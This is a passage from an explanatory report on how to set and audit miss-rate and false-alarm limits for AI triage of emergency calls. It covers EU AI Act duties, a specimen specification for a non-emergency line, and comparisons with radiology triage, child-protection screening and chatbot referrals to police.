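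The common rule should limit the miss rate, not the false omission rate, which looks low wherever emergencies are rare. It should also set the definition of an emergency, because changing the definition alone moved Vaud's miss rate from 14.1% to 7.7%. Local services can set their own false-alarm limits, since those depend on how many crews they have.

Choosing the maximum miss rate is harder. All five services in the earlier comparison missed more than 5% of emergencies, so a 5% limit that applied only to AI could block software that misses fewer emergencies than the staff do. Applying the same limit to staff would force many services to raise far more false alarms.

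A regulator could instead require that AI miss no more emergencies than the staff it replaces, measured on the same calls. That rule is too weak by itself, because a service whose staff miss 46% of emergencies could buy software that misses 45%. The regulator would also need to set a maximum miss rate, at least for conditions such as cardiac arrest, where minutes matter most.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

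Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" as high-risk, which means they are legal but must meet extra requirements. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) quotes the entry in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. The entry also covers systems that dispatch or prioritise police, fire and medical crews, and systems that triage emergency patients.

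The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation, give examples.

| What the AI does | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Assigns a level of urgency to calls to 112, the European emergency number | high-risk |
| Listens to a live call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | high-risk |
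| Picks out life-threatening calls in the queue before anyone answers | high-risk |
| Transcribes calls and identifies keywords without judging urgency | not high-risk |
| Shows commanders where casualties are, without ranking them | exempt, as a narrow preparatory task |

Under the draft, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to make the final decision. Seattle's assurance that dispatchers have the final say would therefore not exempt similar software in Europe.

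Only a small difference separates transcription from triage. A tool that picks out keywords falls outside the category, but one that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency falls inside it. Yet a transcription error can cause a missed emergency just as a wrong priority code can.

The examples don't include an AI agent on an ordinary police number. Such an agent still seems to classify emergency calls if it decides which callers to transfer to a dispatcher, because it is separating emergencies from other calls. A supplier might argue that its agent handles only non-emergency calls, since the draft takes its idea of an emergency call from telecoms law, where the caller's aim is to get emergency help.

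### Who has to do what under the Act

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the software supplier, and the deployer, here the call centre.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This comes close to requiring an error limit, but the article does not specify the metric or the threshold, so the provider makes the first decision about how many missed emergencies are acceptable.

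The Commission's *Article 15* calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy", again without a number. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must state the system's purpose, limitations and accuracy in the instructions for use, along with how the accuracy was measured. A provider could truthfully declare a low false omission rate and leave out a much higher miss rate. A centre should therefore ask for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which all the rates are calculated.

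**Human oversight.** *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what Article 14 expects of the people overseeing a system. They should understand its limitations, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. People who can override a system may still reject correct advice. Copenhagen's dispatchers could ignore any alert, and they missed 22 cardiac arrests with the alert on screen.

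Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility for over-trust is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the problem. But the call centre controls dispatchers' workload and training, and whether they get into trouble for ignoring a prompt, so a warning in the manual will achieve little by itself.

**Running the system.** The Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. The deployer must also monitor how the system works and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for auditing small groups of callers, which can take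 several years.

Deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Seattle's fire department didn't do this for more than two years. The article makes no exception for medical emergencies and does not specify how to inform a caller during one. A recorded announcement would delay every call by a few seconds, and almost no callers would see a notice on the centre's website before they rang.

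**Impact assessment.** The Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups it could harm, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Commission's *Recital 96* includes healthcare among these public services, so a private ambulance company might also have to do an assessment.

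This duty may not cover some of the most clinical systems. It applies to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, but the draft guidelines classify some triage software as high-risk under the medical device rules. The centre would need to do the assessment if both apply, but not if the medical device rules apply instead of Annex III.

**Monitoring after launch.** The provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, some of which may come from deployers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. A provider normally can't see hospital records, so it won't learn about most missed emergencies unless the call centre finds and reports them.

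**The company behind the language model.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the supplier and the company whose model it uses to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. If someone turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share the system's known failure modes, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

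Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* adds that, under the draft guidance, companies selling multi-purpose AI should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documents, marketing and contracts, or they take on the high-risk duties. This gives model developers a reason to forbid emergency triage. A centre that built its own triage tool on such a model could then have to meet the provider's duties without help from the company that knows the model best.

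### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of Annex III, including emergency-call software | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk because of product law, including some medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
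| Already in use before those dates and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A public centre that installs software in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner, though suppliers will probably argue that it doesn't count.

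The same amendment lets deployers process sensitive data, such as a caller's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It requires strict safeguards, but it removes one obstacle to comparing miss rates between groups.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for its advice and do not have to rely mainly on it. Software that prompts dispatchers may not qualify for this exemption, because many dispatchers are not health professionals and have only seconds to decide. An AI agent that takes noise complaints is unlikely to count as a medical device, even though someone having a stroke may call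 it.

Device law requires evidence that a product is safe and effective for its stated purpose, but sets no general maximum for missed emergencies. Standards for 911 centres do set numerical targets, mostly for speed. NENA, an association of 911 professionals, recommends answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20, but a centre can meet that standard and still give a heart attack call the wrong priority.

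In the United Kingdom, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The NHS in England also has two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Each side must list what could go wrong, have a clinician oversee the work, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Each side also defines what is acceptable, so the standards set no maximum miss rate either.

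England's response-time targets do not limit missed emergencies, because they depend on the category the call was given. If a call handler puts a stroke in the two-hour category and the ambulance arrives after 110 minutes, the service has met its target for that call.

### A specimen specification

None of these rules gives a number, so a centre has to set its own. The sample specification below is for an AI agent on a non-emergency line that takes 100,000 calls a year. About 1,000 of those calls are emergencies, 300 of which are life-threatening. **All figures are illustrative.** "Developer" means the software supplier and the company whose model it uses, and "deployer" means the call centre.

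| Line | Specimen wording | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | The agent either keeps a call or transfers it to a dispatcher immediately. This document covers one named version of the software. | Deployer; developer names the version |
| Emergency | Later records show that someone needed help within an hour of the call, or within minutes if life-threatening. Two reviewers decide without knowing what the agent did. | Deployer |
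| Miss limits | Life-threatening: below 2%. Other emergencies: below 5%. Both with 95% confidence. | Deployer |
| Test before launch | Staff listen to every call and can take over. The agent passes with at most 1 miss in 236 life-threatening emergencies and at most 10 in 336 others. | Deployer runs it; developer keeps the version fixed |
| False-alarm budget | The agent transfers at most 10% of non-emergency calls, or 9,900 a year. At two minutes each, they take 330 hours of dispatchers' time. | Deployer |
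| Cost ratio | One missed emergency counts as 600 unnecessary transfers. The ratio decides only between settings that meet the miss limits and the budget. | Deployer; developer makes the threshold adjustable |
| When unsure | The agent transfers anyone it cannot understand after one repeat, anyone who asks for a person, and any call about someone who is unconscious, not breathing or under attack. | Deployer writes the rule; developer builds it |
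| When offline | Calls go straight to staff, and a warning appears on every dispatcher's screen. | Developer builds it; deployer keeps enough staff |
| Audit | The centre follows up 4,000 randomly chosen calls a year that the agent kept, with extra weight on doubtful ones. It publishes misses by caller group, with their margins of error. | Deployer; developer supplies logs |
| Changes | The developer gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or prompt. The new version must pass a repeat test on recorded calls first. | Developer; deployer approves |
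| Shut-off | The centre stops the agent after an unannounced change, after it keeps a call about someone who is not breathing, or when the whole 95% confidence interval for a miss rate is above its limit. | Deployer |
| Signatures | The medical director signs the definition, miss limits and shut-off rule. The council signs the budget and cost ratio. The developer signs its declared accuracy and the rule on changes. All signatures expire after a year. | Both |

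The deployer fills in every line of the specification that weighs one harm against another. The developer is responsible for what the software can do and for not changing it without the centre's agreement. In the EU, the provider would still have to set its own test thresholds, but the centre could demand stricter ones in the contract.

The cost ratio here is much higher than the 20 in the earlier examples because a false alarm takes two minutes of a dispatcher's time instead of an hour of an ambulance crew's. If an hour costs about the same for both, a ratio of 20 for ambulances corresponds to 600 for transfers, which gives a threshold of about 0.17%. A language model may not give usable probabilities that small, so the centre should choose among settings by testing them on reviewed calls.

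Collecting the 236 life-threatening emergencies for the launch test would take over nine months. An agent with true miss rates of 0.5% for these and 2% for the others would pass both parts of the test only about six times in ten. Using more cases would give good software a better chance of passing, but staff would have to listen in for longer.

Both settings of the invented centre's software would probably fail. Setting A misses 15% of emergencies, and setting B misses 5%, which leaves no margin below the limit for uncertainty. But if staff on the same line miss 10%, rejecting B would result in twice as many missed emergencies as accepting it. The specification should therefore record the staff's miss rate next to the limits. Here, the council could allow B for a fixed period and publish its reasons, or the centre could keep staff on the line and have the software prompt them.

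A small centre can write such a document, but to check whether the software meets its limits, the centre would have to pool results with others that use the same software version and the same definition of an emergency. On its own, a centre with a tenth of the calls would need almost eight years to collect 236 life-threatening emergencies.

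## Whether such specifications carry over to other high-stakes triage

A written specification like the sample one for a non-emergency line relies on five features of emergency calls:

- Doctors and call centres can roughly agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.
- For most callers, later records show whether there was one.
- A false alarm mostly costs time and vehicles, and rarely hurts the caller.
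- Few callers try to deceive the service.
- If the software fails or is unsure, a dispatcher can take the call or send an ambulance.

Other organisations also use software to pick out urgent cases, but they often lack some of these features.

| | Scans waiting for a radiologist | Reports to a child-protection hotline | Conversations with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of an emergency | yes | partly | partly |
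| Outcome can be checked later | yes | only indirectly | rarely |
| False alarm mostly costs resources | yes | no | no |
| Little deception | yes | no | no |
| Safe fallback | yes | no | only for milder responses |

### Scans waiting for a radiologist

Hospitals use triage software to flag scans that may show an emergency so that radiologists read them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for this software, reprinted in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires manufacturers to report its accuracy with confidence intervals. They must also break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, and report how well the triage itself works, for example whether clinicians read the prioritised scans sooner. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

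One cleared product, BriefCase, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, BriefCase's test used 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapsed lung. Sensitivity was 94.2% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%) and specificity was 90.8%, which works out to eight missed cases and 44 false alerts.

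BriefCase would fail a 5% limit on misses, since its miss rate was 5.8% and could be as high as 10.1%. But this kind of software doesn't remove any scans from the ordinary queue, so a radiologist still reads the scans it missed, only later. A caller whom an AI agent wrongly reassures may get no second assessment, so the same miss rate would do far more harm on a phone line.

False alerts are also fairly harmless here. In a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same accuracy would produce nearly ten false alerts for each real one. The radiologist would have had to read those scans anyway, so the harm is a longer wait for the patients whose scans are pushed back. If ten scans in a queue of 100 move to the front, the average position of the other 90 moves from about 50th to about 55th. Flagging scans when in doubt is reasonable as long as the software flags few of them.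 If it flagged half the queue, the average flagged scan would still be about 25th in line.

A hospital can also check outcomes more easily than an ambulance service can. A radiologist reads every scan, whether or not the software flags it, so the hospital learns about most misses without searching for them. The main risk is that radiologists may read a scan less carefully if they know the software didn't flag it. To avoid this, the readers who set the reference standard should not see the software's result.

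Published tests provide less evidence about whether patients benefit. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, evaluation mainly consists of testing the software on its own, and one of the usual measures is the time until it sends a notification. For BriefCase, that was 13.1 seconds. The patient benefits only once somebody responds, and the Copenhagen trial showed that trained staff can ignore correct alerts. A hospital should therefore set its limit on the time until a radiologist reads the scan.

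### Reports to a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect since August 2016, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The model draws on the county's records about everyone involved and gives the report a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater chance that the child will later be removed from home. The county calls the highest scores "mandatory screen-in", which makes an investigation the default, although a supervisor can decide against one.

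The county can't simply check later whether the model was right, because an investigation may change what happens to the child. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports and investigates the 100 with the highest scores. Without the investigations, 40 of those 100 children would come to serious harm, but the investigations prevent half of these cases. Among the 900 children whose families the county doesn't investigate, 20 come to harm.

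| | What would have happened without help | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed children in investigated families | 40 | 20 |
| Harmed children in other families | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 80% |

When the county prevents harm that its model predicted, the prediction looks wrong, so protecting children better makes the model look less accurate. An ambulance service has the same problem when a patient recovers on the way to hospital, but the crew has usually recorded the patient's condition by then.

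Using removal from home as the outcome can cause the opposite error. The county decides on removals, and it can hardly remove a child from a family it has never investigated. A high score that leads to an investigation therefore makes the predicted removal more likely, whereas sending an ambulance does not make a heart attack more likely.

An earlier version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that this outcome was less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect. A hostile neighbour can report a family twice when nothing is wrong, and a badly treated child may never be reported again. Hospital injury records are a better check because the screening office doesn't control them. The model's developers compared its scores with such records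 in a 2020 study listed in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. But most neglect doesn't put a child in hospital, and children also get hurt by accident.

A false alarm can hurt the child. A needless investigation can frighten a family and add to the records the county consults next time, and a needless removal separates a child from parents who did nothing wrong. By the threshold formula, a county that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate when the risk is above about 9%. If it considers leaving a child in danger only twice as bad as needlessly removing one, it should not remove a child unless the risk is above 33%. A risk between those thresholds would justify an investigation but not a removal.

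The county's evaluation of a later version of the model shows how hard it is to tell whether extra caution was worthwhile. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), the county investigated substantially more of the high-scoring reports about neglect and similar concerns. Among the reports it investigated, the share of children whose cases it accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. That could mean more false alarms, but the share also fell for reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so policy changes may explain at least part of the drop.

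Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank, and may have disappeared for removals, after the county introduced the model and changed its practices. The summary also reports closely matching findings from other studies, including a randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado. These findings don't show how many children in either place were left unprotected.

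A randomised trial can help show whether a model that scores child-welfare reports benefits children. If screeners see the score for a random half of reports, researchers can compare injuries treated in hospital and removals from home between the two halves, without knowing which individual decisions were right. A limit on the miss rate does require that knowledge, so a county would do better to require evidence that children fare better with the model than without it.

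### Conversations that a company reports to the police

An AI company that reports a conversation to the police acts without being asked, unlike a dispatcher answering an emergency call or a county responding to a hotline call about a family. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and investigators assess the more serious cases using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has not said how likely the harm must be, or how much worse it considers a missed attack than a needless police visit.

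The attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows what can happen when the threshold for alerting police is too high. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the future attacker's account. Reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and OpenAI would report the account it banned. The attacker had also used a second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Few callers to an ambulance service have a reason to evade its triage in this way.

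OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The number alone can't show whether the new criteria are too strict or too loose.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Software with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 99 of them, along with about 100,000 other people. Because attackers are so rare, only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

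Officers sometimes hurt people during visits, and the harm of a false alarm should include that. If one visit in 10,000 ended with somebody being shot, 100,000 visits would mean ten people shot, nearly all of whom had planned nothing. Someone could argue that the police should still visit everyone flagged, because an attack is more than 1,000 times as bad as a police visit. The harm from the visits, including the shootings, might be smaller than the harm from the attacks, but that would justify the visits only if they prevented the attacks, and nobody knows how often they would.

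Reviewers could raise the share of dangerous users from one in 1,000 to one in 20 by keeping 90% of the real attackers and dismissing all but 1.7% of the others. That would leave about 89 attackers and 1,700 other people. This standard is demanding for reviewers who have only a conversation to go on.

In November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, got annoyed with an answer from Anthropic's Claude and wrote that he would blow up the company's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Kim (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, that officers went to his home eight days after the message while a tactical unit stood by. They found no explosives and decided that he posed no danger. The false alarm frightened a man over an outburst, and the referral would have come too late to stop an attack planned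 for that week.

A wrong referral could do someone much more harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the police held for 54 days after OpenAI reported conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The published facts don't show whether the referral saved a child or led to an innocent man being jailed.

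If the police intervene and no attack follows, the company can't tell whether they prevented one. In Florida, deputies arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun. She told them she used AI like a diary (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She is charged with making a written threat, so even a conviction would not show that she intended to carry it out.

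Some cases have better evidence. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article, describes a former Goldman Sachs analyst who wrote to ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Detectives compared the conversations with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The texts showed that the danger extended beyond his conversations with ChatGPT, but not what he would have done.

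The article also warns that people who fear surveillance, including people who need help, may stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts. A company's error rates could then worsen even if its software didn't change, because the most dangerous users would reveal less for it to detect.

### Alerting a friend or parent

OpenAI treats conversations about self-harm differently and, to respect users' privacy, doesn't automatically refer them to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate someone for the company to notify instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that software looks for signs of serious danger and ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. The contact gets a short message with no transcript.

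OpenAI acknowledges that these messages may sometimes be wrong. But the user has agreed to them in advance and chosen who receives them, so a false alarm may cause no more than an awkward phone call. That justifies a much lower threshold for sending a message than for sending armed officers, even if the software and the conversation are the same.

The feature protects only people who have set it up. More than a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm each week, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. If 5% of the people in serious danger had set up a contact and the system recognised 90% of those cases, it would alert someone in only 4.5% of emergencies. A miss rate for the software alone would leave out people without a contact, just as Copenhagen's 85% sensitivity left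 out the calls that its software never analysed.

Parents of teenagers can also get alerts. A test by Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, produced two alerts from 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Two in 450 would be a catch rate only if every prompt called for an alert. If parents were told about every sad remark, teenagers would soon confide elsewhere. Alerts to parents also need a different threshold from alerts to a chosen friend, because a few teenagers are in danger from their parents.

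OpenAI has other responses that do little harm if wrong. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and the company may pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures resemble the lower priorities in dispatch, but they are not a safe fallback when someone is about to attack, since the Tumbler Ridge attack happened even though OpenAI had banned the account.

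### Agents that act in several steps

An emergency has to pass each of OpenAI's checks in turn before anyone calls the police. An AI agent can work similarly, for example by sorting a message, questioning the sender and then deciding whether to alert a person. If each of three checks catches 98% of the emergencies that reach it, together they catch about 94% (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). They miss 5.9%, nearly three times the 2% that a single check misses.

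The effect depends on how the system combines the screens. The table assumes that each screen also flags 10% of non-emergencies and that the screens' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Emergencies caught | Non-emergencies escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 98% | 10% |
| Three screens, all of which must flag the case | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| Three screens, any of which can escalate the case | over 99.99% | 27.1% |

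Requiring the screens to agree before escalating makes sense when a false alarm can injure someone, and letting any screen escalate makes sense when a false alarm only takes a minute of a dispatcher's time. But if all three screens use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, they would catch 98% of emergencies and escalate 10% of other cases under either arrangement, so the extra screens would add nothing.

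An organisation should therefore set its limit for the whole chain. To catch 95% of emergencies overall, each of three independent screens would have to catch 98.3%. Showing that a screen meets that rate would take 176 emergencies without a miss, while showing that the whole chain catches 95% would take 59. Results for each step are still useful for finding the cause of a miss. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software flagged the account and the failure came at human review, so a test of the software alone would have counted that account as a success.

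**Repeated decisions.** An agent that estimates the risk after every answer has several chances to make the same mistake. If it closes a case as soon as its estimate drops below a threshold, and each estimate has an independent 2% chance of wrongly doing so in an emergency, it will have closed 9.6% of emergencies after five estimates. If it instead escalates as soon as the estimate rises above a threshold, repeated estimates lead to more false alarms. Copenhagen's software worked this way and made a new estimate every second. In either case, the organisation has to test the threshold on complete conversations, because the error rate for a single estimate understates the rate for a whole conversation.

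An agent also affects what evidence the transcript contains, because it chooses the questions. The confused elderly father in the earlier example may be having a stroke. If the agent books a routine visit without asking when the confusion began, the transcript contains no sign of the danger, and an auditor who reads only the transcript would probably approve the decision. Auditors need the patient's later records, or test callers who reveal a fact only when asked, like Verily's simulated patients.

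An agent may also stop asking questions too early, especially if its developer rewards short conversations. Dispatch protocols deal with this by making some questions compulsory. Similarly, an agent might be allowed to close a case only after asking whether the person is awake, is breathing normally and has suddenly got worse. If cardiac arrest is possible, the agent should escalate first and ask the remaining questions afterwards, as a dispatcher would.

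That order is wrong when the next step can hurt somebody. An agent that is unsure about a violent message should pass it to a trained reviewer before anyone calls the police. Escalating an uncertain case is much easier to defend when it means a closer look, although a reviewer reading a stranger's private conversation is still an intrusion.

### Which parts of the method transfer

Estimating the probability of harm separately from weighing the consequences of errors is useful in all three settings. Allegheny County already does this, since its model produces a score and the county decides which scores lead to an investigation. Reviewers applying the phrase "imminent and credible" have to judge the danger and the acceptable number of false alarms at once, so two reviewers who agree that a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone could still disagree about calling the police.

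An organisation can state how many extra false alarms it would accept to catch one more real case, even if it can't measure its errors well. When OpenAI loosened its criteria, it accepted more needless referrals in return for fewer missed attacks. It could say how many more needless referrals it considers acceptable for each additional attacker it reports. It would need separate ratios for police referrals, alerts to a chosen contact and account bans, because a mistake does different harm in each case. People outside the company should help set the ratio for police referrals, since they include both the potential victims and the people the police may visit.

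Hospitals can sample dismissed cases with almost no extra work, because radiologists read every scan. A child-protection agency can compare hospital records with the reports it did not investigate, without troubling more families. An AI company can have new reviewers reread a random sample of the conversations that earlier reviewers dismissed.

Rereading the dismissed flags is a much better use of reviewers' time than sampling conversations the software never flagged, provided the company makes clear that the result leaves out everyone the software missed. If reviewers read the conversations of 100,000 unflagged users and found no attackers, there could still be as many as 3,000 attackers among 100 million users, 30 times the number in the earlier example. The company would have invaded the privacy of 100,000 people and learned almost nothing about its miss rate.

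Companies could also publish more about their decisions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists the number of reports the company made of suspected child exploitation, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not promised referral counts by country. A useful report would give the number of cases that reached each stage, how often second reviewers disagreed with a dismissal, and what the police found.

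Most of the figures from dispatch should not be reused for other kinds of triage. The 5% limit was borrowed from trauma care and was already a poor fit for phone calls. The cost ratios of 20 and 600 reflected the time of crews and dispatchers, so they don't apply to removing a child or sending armed police. The requirement of 59 emergencies without a miss does carry over to any test of a 5% limit. A hospital could find 59 cases of collapsed lung in its archive within a day, but no AI company is likely to have the conversations of 59 people it knows later attacked someone.
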